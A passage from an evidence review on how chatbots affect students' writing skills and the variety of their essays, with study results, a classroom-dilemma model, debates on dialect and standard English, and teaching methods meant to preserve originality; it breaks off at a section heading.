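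In the first trial, the former AI users solved 57% of these problems and the control group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and AI users could pass that check by copying. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group, so the control group had lost far more of its weaker members. In the second trial, everyone took a short unaided test first, and the former AI users solved 71% of the problems against the control group's 77%. This gap was about a third as large as the first, but still statistically significant after a session of about 15 minutes.

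The table shows the second trial's results according to how people said they had used the chatbot.

| | Share of the AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

These results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is harmless, because people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who ignored it beat the control group by 12 points, although neither group had used AI. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and those who asked for answers may have differed from the rest too. The groups did about equally well on the first test, but it had only three easy problems.

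Rismanchian and colleagues' evidence comes from nearly three years of students' ordinary study. In supervised tests, where chatbots would have been harder to use, students did worse on problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot, relative to the graph problems. This fits the second step well, provided that nothing else caused the difference.

But more effort doesn't always mean more learning. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, includes an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Some students received the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others first had to work through encouragement and hints. The second group reported more mental effort but scored lower on the later test.

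### Essays written after the help has gone

Contractor and Reyes provide more direct evidence on writing. About a week after the first session, all their students took another test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, without AI or any other resources. Students who had earlier had access to AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the test (an effect size of 0.21), and their essays received higher quality ratings (an effect size of 0.24). Both results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they are better evidence against a large loss than for a gain.

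The few students who had mainly used AI to do the work for them seem to have fared differently. Their first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but their unaided essays scored slightly below. This fits the convenience trap, but these students made up only 9% of the AI users, probably six or seven people, and they had chosen to use AI that way.

Contractor and Reyes also measured homogenisation. The average cosine similarity between essays on the same question was 0.788 in the control group, and access to AI changed it by only 0.003. The difference was also close to zero a week later. They suggest this is because essay questions have many valid answers.

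But one of the study's questions named the three barriers to carbon capture that every essay had to discuss, and everyone assigned that topic had the same introductory reading. The essays would have been fairly similar even without AI, so AI had less scope to make them more alike. A detector classed only about 29% of the text in the AI group as AI-generated, so the essays of students who had AI write for them could have become more alike without much effect on the group's average similarity.

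### The Stanford review

The Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, published on 10 November 2026, draws on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 met its standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the others are descriptive studies or reviews that didn't try to test it, but the standard is also strict. The latest batch of 868 papers included 201 randomised trials, natural experiments and similar designs, and 32 papers passed. A language model did the first screening, so it may have discarded some good studies.

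Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. In one study they describe, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, with only 24 Canadian students, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the code.

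This supports the second step of the argument for students who hand over the work, but most of the newer studies are about university students, often in science or computing. The review found no evidence on whether gains last. It sorts results by subject and by students' social and emotional outcomes, not by how much their work differs, so it doesn't help with the question of homogenisation.

Larger summaries of the research aren't necessarily more reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that each pooled earlier results on AI in education. All reached a positive conclusion, but the audit found serious flaws.

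### The comparison with calculators

Inoshita and colleagues argue that generative AI takes over part of people's reasoning, while calculators and search engines changed only the information people had to reason with. This is their reply to people who doubt the convenience trap, who often point out that calculators also spare students effort and that schools have adapted to them.

The distinction between tools that support a student's reasoning and tools that replace it isn't very clean. A calculator carries out every step of a long division, and a chatbot that explains inflation gives a student something to reason with. The number of good answers a task has matters more for homogenisation. If thirty students multiply 17 by 23 on their calculators, they should all get 391. But if they ask a chatbot whether cities should ban cars, they may never see many of the good answers.

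The comparison shows that skipping practice isn't always a loss. A student who never learns to format a bibliography by hand can still have plenty to say. Searching for the right word or working out an objection is different, because that is how she finds out what she thinks.

### Whether an unpractised student can judge the output

The third step is the least tested. *From tool to scaffold*, a study of Saudi learners of English, warns that students who are weak in critical thinking may be unable to question a chatbot's output or notice what it has made up. This is plausible, but it is a caution about where the study's method might fail, not a finding.

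Ease of use could plausibly narrow a second-language writer's range. A learner who knows only "good" may accept "beneficial" without realising that "humane" would have been closer to what she meant. In the study of translation students who edited GPT-5's French, even master's students seemed to miss more mistakes when they had the more fluent draft.

Recognising good writing is easier than producing it. Most people can tell that a speech is dull without being able to write a better one, and a learner usually understands many more words than she uses. A student could therefore reject a chatbot's suggestion because it doesn't sound like her, even if she can't find a replacement straight away.

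Knowing how to use the tool may also matter more than knowing the subject. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, studied machine learning for three days. Those who were better at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers gained more from having ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge made no difference to how much students gained. So a student may be able to learn to question a chatbot before she knows much about the topic. The experiment didn't test whether she could then write something different.

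### Whether reliance grows

Students are relying on chatbots more. In HEPI's surveys of British undergraduates, the share who put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% to 12% in two years. The convenience trap is one possible explanation, but better tools, tighter deadlines and classmates who do the same would also increase use, even if no student had lost any skill. If the trap is the cause, reliance should grow fastest among students whose unaided writing is getting worse. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same students for a year or more.

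Lost practice could make students more reliant on AI in one way by leading them to give up sooner. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 7% in the control group. But everyone with AI access, taken together, skipped 10%, and the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Skipping also didn't reduce participants' pay. A student with an essay due has more reason to keep going, though she can usually still turn to the chatbot.

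Students may also lose their ambition to write well. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the effects of ChatGPT and automated writing evaluation on students' writing*, divided 150 second-year students at a Chinese university into three groups for eleven weeks. One used ChatGPT, one used an older kind of program that scores and corrects writing, and one was a control group. The ChatGPT group ended with the highest writing scores, but its members' image of the writers they hoped to become in their second language (their "ideal L2 writing self") weakened.

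A student who no longer pictures herself writing good English has less reason to practise it. But Inoshita and colleagues note that the evidence for this decline is qualitative, which makes its size harder to judge than the size of the gain in scores. The students may also have become more realistic after comparing their sentences with ChatGPT's every week.

*Beyond grammar* (2026) found more encouraging results among 53 university students learning Chinese. Over eight weeks, students who received feedback from ChatGPT improved more than those who relied on their teacher. They also gained more confidence as writers, including in coming up with ideas. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a student can feel more able to write next week's essay with ChatGPT's help while caring less about becoming a good writer.

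Experience with AI may also make students less impressed by it. At the end of Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points. Those allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, close to the actual effect of 3.9. If students depend on AI partly because they overrate it, using it could correct that mistake.

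### Help as a temporary support

Teachers have long used scaffolding, which is help that they later withdraw, such as the first half of a sentence or a list of useful phrases. A chatbot could serve the same purpose, in which case relying on it at first would be a normal part of learning.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned some learners to be steered towards using an AI tool to learn, for instance by withholding answers or requiring them to take notes. In four of the six, those learners later did better on tests than people who had used the same tool without steering, with effect sizes from 0.13 to 0.78.

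These experiments, however, compare AI users with other AI users, not with students who had no AI. For example, students who had used GPT Tutor did much better than those who had used GPT Base after both tools were taken away, but mainly because they avoided the loss seen with GPT Base. They ended up about where a textbook would have left them, so GPT Tutor did no harm but didn't teach them anything extra.

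The support also has to be designed. The Saudi learners kept logs of their AI use and had to check its output. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that disadvantaged students benefited from an AI mentor that was not allowed to supply answers. An ordinary chatbot will write the whole essay for anyone who asks, and it won't reduce its help as the student improves.

### Who relies most

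Less confident writers probably leave the most work to AI, which would mean that the students who most need practice skip it. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Picton and colleagues in which students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to AI's text, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt it wholesale.

Weak students aren't necessarily more likely to use AI at all, though. At Middlebury, grades didn't predict who used the chatbot, but the average grade was 3.68 out of 4, so the sample contained few weak students. The best predictor was how often a student already used AI for academic work. Some people also avoid letting AI write for them even when it would be easy. In Abdulhai and colleagues' essay experiment, 12 of the 55 participants with a chatbot refused to let it generate any of their essay.

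The students who lose the most practice by using a chatbot may differ from those whose own essays would add the most variety to the class. A hesitant writer who would have produced the standard three reasons and a rebuttal adds little variety with or without a chatbot. The class loses more when a student with an odd, half-formed idea about bus drivers drops it because the chatbot's version seems more like a proper essay. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on which students AI helps or harms most, so nobody can yet say how common either case is.

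### A second trap, between students

Even if chatbots didn't weaken anyone's skills, students could still end up worse off as a class. Suppose each student in a class of 30 gets a benefit worth 4 marks from using a chatbot. Each user also makes the class's work slightly more alike, which harms every student, including the user, by the equivalent of 0.2 marks, perhaps because they hear fewer new arguments in discussion. If all 30 use it, each student loses the equivalent of 6 marks, which is more than the 4 they gain.

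A student who starts using the tool gains 4 and loses 0.2 from her own use, so she is 3.8 better off whatever the others do. But if all 30 students use it, each gains 4 and loses 30 × 0.2 = 6, leaving everyone 2 worse off than if nobody had used it.

| Number of users | Each user | Each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.8 | −0.2 |
| 10 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 20 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 29 | −1.8 | −5.8 |
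| 30 | −2.0 | – |

The two traps call for different remedies. A student who realises that she is losing practice has a selfish reason to stop using the tool. In the second trap, a student who stops while the other 29 carry on goes from −2 to −5.8, so she has a selfish reason to continue even if she understands the problem.

If using the tool gives a student a benefit b but causes a loss c to each of the n students in the class, the trap exists when c < b < n × c. In the class of 30, b is 4, which lies between 0.2 and 6. In a seminar of 12, universal use would cause each student a loss of 2.4 and leave everyone 1.6 better off. Everyone in the class of 30 would also be better off, by 2.5, if c were 0.05. The result therefore depends heavily on the figure of 0.2, which is invented. Researchers have measured how much more alike assisted texts become, but not how much that harms a classmate.

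The example also assumes that every additional user does the same damage. If the first 15 do no harm because there is still plenty of variety, and each later one lowers everyone's result by 0.2, universal use does 3 worth of damage to each student and leaves everyone 1 better off. But if every user does equal damage and the teacher marks on a curve, the benefit of 4 disappears once everyone has it, and they all end up 6 worse off.

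In a class that discusses its essays, students lose something when their classmates' work becomes more alike. If students never see each other's essays, the loss falls mainly on the teacher, who has to read thirty similar ones.

Doshi and Hauser saw the same kind of dilemma in their story experiment, and something similar may be happening in science. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which researchers who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while scientists studied a narrower range of topics. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, but the incentive is the same as in the class of 30. A researcher who gave up AI to protect the variety of her field would alone lose any advantage it gave her.

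## When convergence is a loss and when it is a gain

In the example of the class of 30, each student who used a chatbot left every classmate worse off by the equivalent of 0.2 marks. The figure is based on the assumption that people benefit from variety in other people's work. Defenders of variety argue that it helps groups solve problems, lets readers get to know a writer, and keeps minority ways of writing alive. A class can lose one of these benefits and keep the others, because they depend on different kinds of variety.

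### Whether varied groups solve problems better

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that has tested 1,000 applicants and needs a team for a hard problem. It could hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 applicants at random. They argue that the random 20 will do better under certain conditions.

They support this with a simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, a problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries the steps in turn, moves whenever one leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. The next member of the group continues from there, and the group stops when no member can improve on the result. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged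 92.6, while groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), rejected both parts. She showed that the theorem is false as printed because it needs the assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Once corrected, it is trivial. Hong and Page assume that no solver can always find the best solution alone, but that whenever one gets stuck, another can make progress. They then compare a random group, large enough to contain every kind of solver, with a group made up of copies of the best one, a choice that nobody hiring people faces. With six kinds of solver, for example, fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 picks will all be copies of the same solver.

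Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. Groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median random group, and she noted that the score could equally have been called "hostility". But the score is a poor measure of variety. It compares two solvers' lists position by position, so it treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although those two solvers get stuck at the same points. Counting the different steps in each group is more informative. In the examples Thompson prints, which allow steps of up to 20, the ten best solvers have 10 different steps and the ten random ones have 19. The random group has nearly twice as many ways to get past a point where one member is stuck, so variety of methods probably explains its success.

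Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, confirmed the original result: random groups won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They also found a more serious limitation, which is that the values are random, so a solver that does well on one problem is no more likely to do well on the next, and the "best" solvers are just lucky. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, success carried over from one problem to another, and groups of these more genuine experts typically beat diverse groups.

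*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson, while Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to call the theorem irrelevant to democracy. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when. Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson that seems safe. A coach should pick the fastest runners for a relay team, but the model shows that not every team has to work like one.

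Even if the result held everywhere, it would support variety in ideas and methods, not in style. Hong and Page explicitly limit it to differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. The solvers in their model also pass on their progress without misunderstanding and always agree on which of two solutions is better. Students discussing car bans have neither advantage. A shared, clear way of writing would at least reduce misunderstandings, so this argument for varied ideas may be a reason to want more uniform prose.

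### Knowing who is writing

Getting to know a writer depends more on style. A student whose essay Abdulhai and colleagues studied wrote that self-driving cars might sound like "some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future". When asked to expand on the essay's ideas, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced this with "transforming what once seemed like futuristic fiction into a tangible reality". The new version keeps the point but drops the film reference, which gave readers a sense of the student.

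Chatbots can also affect the style of people who avoid them. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026) presents a written discussion among sociolinguists. One of them, the Nigerian doctoral researcher Esther Airemionkhale, rarely uses AI for writing because she fears losing her voice, but she rewords sentences containing "delve" or "underscore" in case reviewers think a chatbot wrote them. In Grimmett's announcement, Sourati describes the opposite pressure, towards a common style. He says that if many people around him wrote in a certain way, he would feel pushed to do the same because it would seem more credible.

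The loss of a personal style matters little in a chemistry report, which people read for facts such as a melting point. It matters more in an admissions essay, because the essay is partly meant to introduce the applicant. Even there, her choice of subject may reveal more about her than her phrasing does.

### Keeping minority ways of writing alive

A variety of English survives if people keep using it, including for serious purposes. This requires styles to differ across a whole population, and one class of students can do little about that.

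In the discussion that Ugwuanyi and colleagues published, Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT-4 to rewrite the abstract of one of her papers in Nigerian English. The result was exaggerated informal speech, with words such as "wahala" (trouble), and it no longer read as academic writing. Christian Mair found that models couldn't keep to British spelling for more than a few paragraphs. He also reports that requests for Nigerian or Jamaican English produce text full of Pidgin or Creole rather than the formal English that educated Nigerians and Jamaicans write.

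These are individual researchers' informal tests, and ChatGPT-4 is an old model. But they suggest that a Nigerian student who wants help with formal Nigerian English may get only American prose or a caricature. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that by treating Standard American English as the default, models reinforce the belief that it is the most appropriate kind of English.

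### The case for shared conventions

Many teachers see some uniformity as an achievement. Readers who know where to expect a claim and its support can concentrate on whether the claim is true. An opinion piece in Education Week (2012) defends the five-paragraph essay (an introduction, three supporting paragraphs and a conclusion) as a form that teaches beginners to support a claim, write topic sentences and use transitions, and that they can build on later. In *How to Write Five Paragraphs*, Thomas Basbøll, who writes about academic writing, treats the essay as training. He has students outline it in key sentences, give each paragraph its own content, and bring the paragraphs together to make one coherent point.

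On this view, a chatbot that makes weak essays as well connected as strong ones has raised the minimum standard of writing. A student with a good point about bus drivers can't get it across in a paragraph that nobody can follow. But Basbøll and *Education Week* are defending what students learn from practising a form, and a chatbot can supply the transitions without teaching students to write them.

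The five-paragraph essay also shows that student writing was uniform long before chatbots. Heinemann's *why the five paragraph essay is a problem now and later* describes students writing the same essay year after year, in subject after subject, often about books they haven't read. In EdSurge's *Is the Five-Paragraph Essay Dead?* (2017), Kristy Olin, a high school English teacher in Texas, complains that teachers can come to care more about the formula than about what students say.

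John Warner, a college writing teacher, wants to get rid of the five-paragraph essay. According to Pacific Standard's *The Five-Paragraph Essay Must Die*, he believes that schools can't fix the teaching of writing without also fixing how they assess it. In an interview reposted as *the five paragraph essay must die* (2018), he objects to rules such as five to seven sentences per paragraph. He also objects to conclusions that repeat the whole of a 500-word essay, because the reader hasn't had time to forget it.

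This history weakens the claim that chatbots ended an age of original student essays. It doesn't show that the uniformity chatbots add is harmless, because Warner and Olin thought the old uniformity did harm too. The template required three reasons, but the student still had to find them, whereas a chatbot can supply them. If schools have taught students that an essay is a form to fill in, it's not surprising that many of them use a chatbot to fill it in.

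### The price of sounding foreign

For second-language writers, the case for convergence is largely about fairness. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, argues that AI translation and editing can reduce inequalities caused by language barriers, and asks institutions to provide equal access and training. It adds that authors must check whether the editing has preserved their meaning.

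*Style over Substance?* (2026) shows that when language models reviewed research papers, changes in the language altered the outcome even though the research stayed the same. A human marker who confuses awkward English with weak thinking makes the same mistake, and a tool that removes the awkwardness spares the student an undeserved penalty.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found the strongest convergence in papers from countries whose languages are very different from English, and describes AI as a partial equaliser. *Resisting Homogenization in EAL Writing Education* (Sun, 2026), a small study of Chinese students writing in English, found that AI made them more fluent and efficient, but weighs these gains against the loss of linguistic and cultural diversity.

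*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* cites evidence that AI detectors disproportionately label non-native writing as AI-generated. A second-language student who writes without AI may therefore be accused of cheating, and may also lose marks for her English.

### Whose standard it is

The main reply to the defenders of convention dates from 1974, when the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), an American organisation of writing teachers, voted 79 to 20 to affirm students' right to their own dialects. CCCC's *Students' Right to Their Own Language* (1974) calls the idea of a standard American dialect a myth. It argues that declaring any dialect unacceptable is an attempt by one social group to dominate another.

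The background statement attributes the standard's prestige to history rather than merit. London's dialect gained its position because political and commercial power was concentrated there, and printing then spread it. Eighteenth-century grammar books taught a rising middle class how to avoid revealing its origins. The statement also argues that "Mary daddy home" means the same as "Mary's daddy is at home", and that a preference for the second is therefore social.

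Critics thought this undervalued correctness. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Students' Right to Their Own Language*, J. Mitchel Morse attacked the statement in *The New York Times* that year by imitating the prose of an imaginary student. But CCCC had refused to condone disorganised or imprecise writing in any dialect. Its parent body, the National Council of Teachers of English, passed its own version, which includes the opportunity to learn the conventions of edited American English (NCTE, 1974). Both sides could therefore welcome a clearer argument, but they disagree about whether a clear argument in another dialect needs correcting.

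CCCC's position is also hard to reconcile with one of the newer arguments for variety unless one of the two is weakened. If dialects differ only on the surface, as CCCC holds, a chatbot can turn a student's dialect into standard English without losing any of her ideas. The loss is then to her identity and culture, which CCCC considers inseparable from dialect. Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, hold that differences in expression reflect differences in thinking, so the same rewrite would threaten her thinking.

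Current work on linguistic justice continues CCCC's argument. The University of Michigan's *Language and Linguistic Justice* describes linguistic justice as an anti-racist approach that questions why universities favour one dialect. In *GenAI* (2024), two writing instructors see chatbots as a chance to stop demanding a single standard English and return to students' own voices. That makes sense if anyone can now produce standard prose in seconds, because producing it no longer demonstrates much.

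Gruber, however, warns in *AI, Grammar, and Global Englishes* that AI seems to put second-language writers on an equal footing while reinforcing the belief in one correct English. Once most of them submit flawless prose, readers may become less patient with those who don't. Each writer would still gain by using AI, and it would be unfair to ask a student to accept lower marks so that English stays varied. The people who set and mark essays have more power than students to change what counts as good English, and they risk less by doing so.

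### Ghafouri's argument about combining ideas

In *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ghafouri (2025) accepts that AI reduces variety within fields but argues that this reduction could increase variety overall. Specialists use terms that outsiders can't follow, so their ideas seldom reach other fields. AI restates those ideas in a common language and turns them into standard "modules", which people in other fields can combine with their own ideas. In Ghafouri's example, a city planner has a chatbot explain a study of fungal networks as if it were describing a transit system, and she learns principles she can use, such as building in alternative routes.

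The benefit depends on what people do with the modules. Ghafouri suggests that innovation (I) may be proportional to the product of three things:

I ∝ λ × Ω × C

Here λ is how well the AI translates between fields, Ω is how much mental work it saves, and C is how critically the user selects and reworks the output. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1. An excellent tool with a passive user might score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.08, while a mediocre tool with a moderately critical user scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.13.

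In support, Ghafouri cites evidence that high-impact scientific papers tend to combine mostly conventional sources with a few from distant fields. Ghafouri also cites an experiment on chains of creative work in which novelty declined when AI worked alone but rose when people and AI worked together.

One objection is that the results will be shallow, because a concept loses its context when a chatbot simplifies it. Ghafouri replies that the user has to restore the context, so the planner must work out whether buses resemble fungi in the ways that matter. That is reasonable for an experienced planner, but a first-year student may know too little about either subject to make that comparison.

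Ghafouri also conflates translating ideas between fields with making those ideas more alike. The planner benefits from a clear explanation of the study, but ecologists don't have to think alike for the chatbot to give one. If their ideas did converge, the chatbot would have fewer of them to pass on. Thirty planners who ask for an analogy may all get the same one, about fungi. Ghafouri makes a good case for a common language between fields, but a much weaker one for reducing the variety of ideas within each field.

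Ghafouri proposes testing two predictions. The first is that solutions to interdisciplinary problems will be most novel when translation, summaries and critical selection are all strong. The second is that AI will help novices more on tasks it already does well, and experts more on tasks where it complements their skills. Both tests are worth running, but neither varies how uniform a field is or measures how much the solutions differ from one another.

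A more direct experiment would give teams material from an unfamiliar field. Half the teams would receive it in one standard style and half in the specialists' own styles. Within each half, some teams would receive a wide range of ideas and others a narrow one. Researchers would count the distinct, workable solutions across all the teams in each condition. Ghafouri's theory holds only if the gain from standard wording outweighs the loss from the narrower range of ideas.

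### One student's essay

Suppose Leila, who grew up speaking Persian, writes an English essay on whether cities should ban cars. She begins with air quality, like most of her class, but then makes an unusual argument that the city owes something to the people it once encouraged to drive. She asks a chatbot to make the essay clearer. The table shows her sentence, the chatbot's version, and a possible light correction.

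| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Leila's | The city made my father to buy car, so city is in debt to him before it can be clean. |
| Chatbot's | Although a ban may create challenges for some drivers, cities can address these through compensation and better public transport. |
| Lightly corrected | The city made my father buy a car, so it is in debt to him before it can be clean. |

The chatbot's version is correct, fits smoothly into the essay, and would probably please a marker who is strict about grammar. But Leila had argued that the city owes compensation even if the ban would succeed without it, while the chatbot presents compensation as a way to manage a side effect. The chatbot also left out her father, who was the reader's best clue to why she cares.

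A defender of shared conventions should prefer the light correction, which removes everything a marker could fairly object to. Someone who takes CCCC's view might say that even this was unnecessary, since the original was clear. But they should agree that the chatbot's version is worse, and so should anyone who values varied ideas. It replaces a question the class could have spent ten minutes arguing about, whether a city can owe its drivers anything, with a call for better public transport, which plenty of the class's essays already make.

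The choice is harder if the unusual part is the order of the argument. Leila might tell her father's story first and reveal her position only in the last line. A chatbot would probably move the position to the top, as would many teachers. That improves the essay if she left her position until the end because she didn't know where else to put it, but it spoils the essay's best effect if she wanted readers to sympathise with her father before learning that she supports the ban. A marker who sees only the final version can't tell which reason she had, and Leila can object only if she notices the change.

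## Teaching methods meant to keep students' work varied

Leila might have kept her father in the essay if she had asked the chatbot to question her argument instead of making it clearer. Teachers and researchers have proposed many similar changes to when students open a chatbot, what they ask it for, and what the assignment is about. Most of the experiments recruited paid online participants rather than students, and some never compared one person's work with another's.

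### Listing ideas before opening a chatbot

A student who sees a chatbot's list of reasons first may find it hard to think of others. If she writes down her own beforehand, she at least has something to compare with the chatbot's list.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of reasons supporting a health claim, such as that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to list at least three ideas of their own first. The final ideas of those who began on their own overlapped less with GPT-4's suggestions (a score of 0.648, against 0.899 for those who started with GPT-4). People who started with GPT-4 also finished less confident in their creativity than they were before the task.

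Part of this result follows from the set-up, since the ideas people wrote alone couldn't have come from GPT-4. The score also combines the overlap with every suggestion a person received. If each suggestion overlaps with someone's idea by 0.3, four suggestions give a score of 0.6 and eight give 0.85, so asking for more suggestions would by itself make people look more dependent on them. Qin and colleagues also didn't measure variety across people, and thirty students could all avoid copying a chatbot but still write about the same topic, such as air quality.

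Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, measured the variety of people's metaphors. They asked 644 people for metaphors about four experiences, such as the most boring class they had sat through, with a short explanation of each metaphor. Some people wrote alone, some saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing, and others wrote their own metaphor and then saw five possible explanations of it. The table shows how similar the average metaphor was to the others in its group, so a higher number means less variety.

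| Help from GPT-4o | Native speakers of English | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Seeing GPT-4o's metaphors before writing their own made people's metaphors more alike, while help with the explanation alone made no significant difference. But people who got help only with the explanation had already written their metaphors, which GPT-4o changed only by translating them on request, so those metaphors were unlikely to converge much. When Dong and Yakura compared metaphors and explanations together, this group's texts were at least as alike as those of people who had received ideas from GPT-4o.

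They interpret this as a convergence of style. It may also be a convergence of reasoning, because writers give their reasons in the explanation, which makes up most of an essay. If a student chooses her own position but lets a chatbot argue for it, the sentence stating that position may be the only one that is her own.

Some students already work in roughly this order. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), which had only eight participants per group, most participants began by writing on their own, and most of those with a chatbot used it in the last fifth of the process. A rule about order would change little if this were typical, but the British surveys suggest it isn't, since two in five students had asked AI for research ideas.

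### Asking for criticism instead of a rewrite

If a chatbot only comments, students have to make the changes themselves, and they can respond to the same comment differently. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* tested a version of this with 247 people, who had five minutes to write each short essay. Some had a single assistant, which was told to comment in at most 50 words and to offer suggestions, not solutions. Others had two assistants, built on different models. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments and the other dealt with logic and evidence.

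The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 among people who wrote alone, 0.748 among those with one chatbot and 0.737 among those with two. Comments from a single chatbot still narrowed the ideas slightly. One participant who asked for help organising the benefits of following the news received a categorised list of arguments, much as if they had asked for ideas.

Using two assistants seems to have prevented the narrowing, but the advantage over using one fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The experiment also can't separate the effect of a second model from that of the counterarguments. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

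The experiment doesn't establish that criticism is better for variety than rewriting, because nobody in it received a rewrite. Inoshita and colleagues did find that the wording of a request changed how deeply a model rewrote text, but their study involved no students. Criticism could also make essays more alike if the chatbot raises the same objection with every student. If it brings up ambulances with a class of thirty, for example, all thirty students could each add a paragraph about them.

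### Tools that ask questions

A developer can build the criticism into the tool, so that it asks questions whatever the student types. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared this with other ways of using GPT-4.1. The 486 participants had to find new uses for car parts. In the question version, the chatbot offered facts and analogies to prompt alternative ideas, then asked about the one the person chose. One participant proposed using a car's cameras for video calls, learned from the chatbot that the cameras work in low light, and turned the idea into a personal security system.

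| Help from GPT-4.1 | Variety of ideas | Experts' quality rating | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |
| Makes suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| Rewrites the idea | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |
| None | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |

Rewriting took the least effort and produced the highest average rating, but also the least variety. Questions preserved much more variety, but no more than an ordinary chatbot did. Maier and colleagues suspect that the ordinary chatbot preserved so much variety partly because some of its users strayed from the task. People who used the ordinary chatbot had no better ideas than people working alone.

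In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for British students. Questions again led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite, but the gap was about half as large (d = 0.39, against 0.76). This time the ordinary chatbot and the suggestions, which had done poorly with the car parts, both did clearly better than the questions. Both experiments are evidence against having a chatbot rewrite an idea in one go, but they don't settle what it should do instead.

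### Giving students different suggestions

A school could also vary what the tool gives each student, without changing students' habits. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes this for stories. In the study, a model played ten characters with different cultural backgrounds and approaches to storytelling. Plots from different characters differed significantly more than plots from the same character, which resembled one another. A tool that gave each student a different character would therefore give the class a wider range of plots to start from.

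That pool may still be less varied than the students' own ideas. Dong and Yakura gave three models the background of each person in their experiment, including age, first language and politics, and set them the same metaphor task. The most varied model's metaphors were about 75% as diverse as those of people writing alone, and less diverse than those of people who had seen GPT-4o's ideas.

*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a technique that steers a chatbot's answers away from the usual ones. In computer tests, it raised the diversity of the answers' meaning by 85% to 167%. Of 16 regular AI users, 11 were willing to use the strong version for several tasks, compared with 3 for the ordinary alternatives. Both results concern the tool's output, and its effect on the work students hand in is unknown.

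### Reading chatbot answers together

A student who sees only one chatbot essay can't tell how typical it is. A teacher can show this by giving a chatbot the assignment ten times and having the class underline whatever recurs. The teacher needs to start a new conversation each time, because asking for ten answers at once (as in verbalized sampling) produces a more varied set than ten students would get by asking separately.

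Stephen Aguilar, an education researcher quoted by Medzerian (2026) in *Is AI making everyone’s writing the same?*, recommends that teachers find out what popular chatbots produce for their assignments and that students critically examine the output together. An example in KQED's *The AI ‘Hivemind’* would make a good trial run. When a researcher repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a 50-word story about a colourful toad, the toad was usually named Ziggy or Pip, and a hungry hawk kept appearing.

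Nobody seems to have tested whether classes that do this write more varied essays. Students might all replace air quality with the next most obvious point. Some might also drop air quality even if it was their best reason.

### Assignments that need the student's own material

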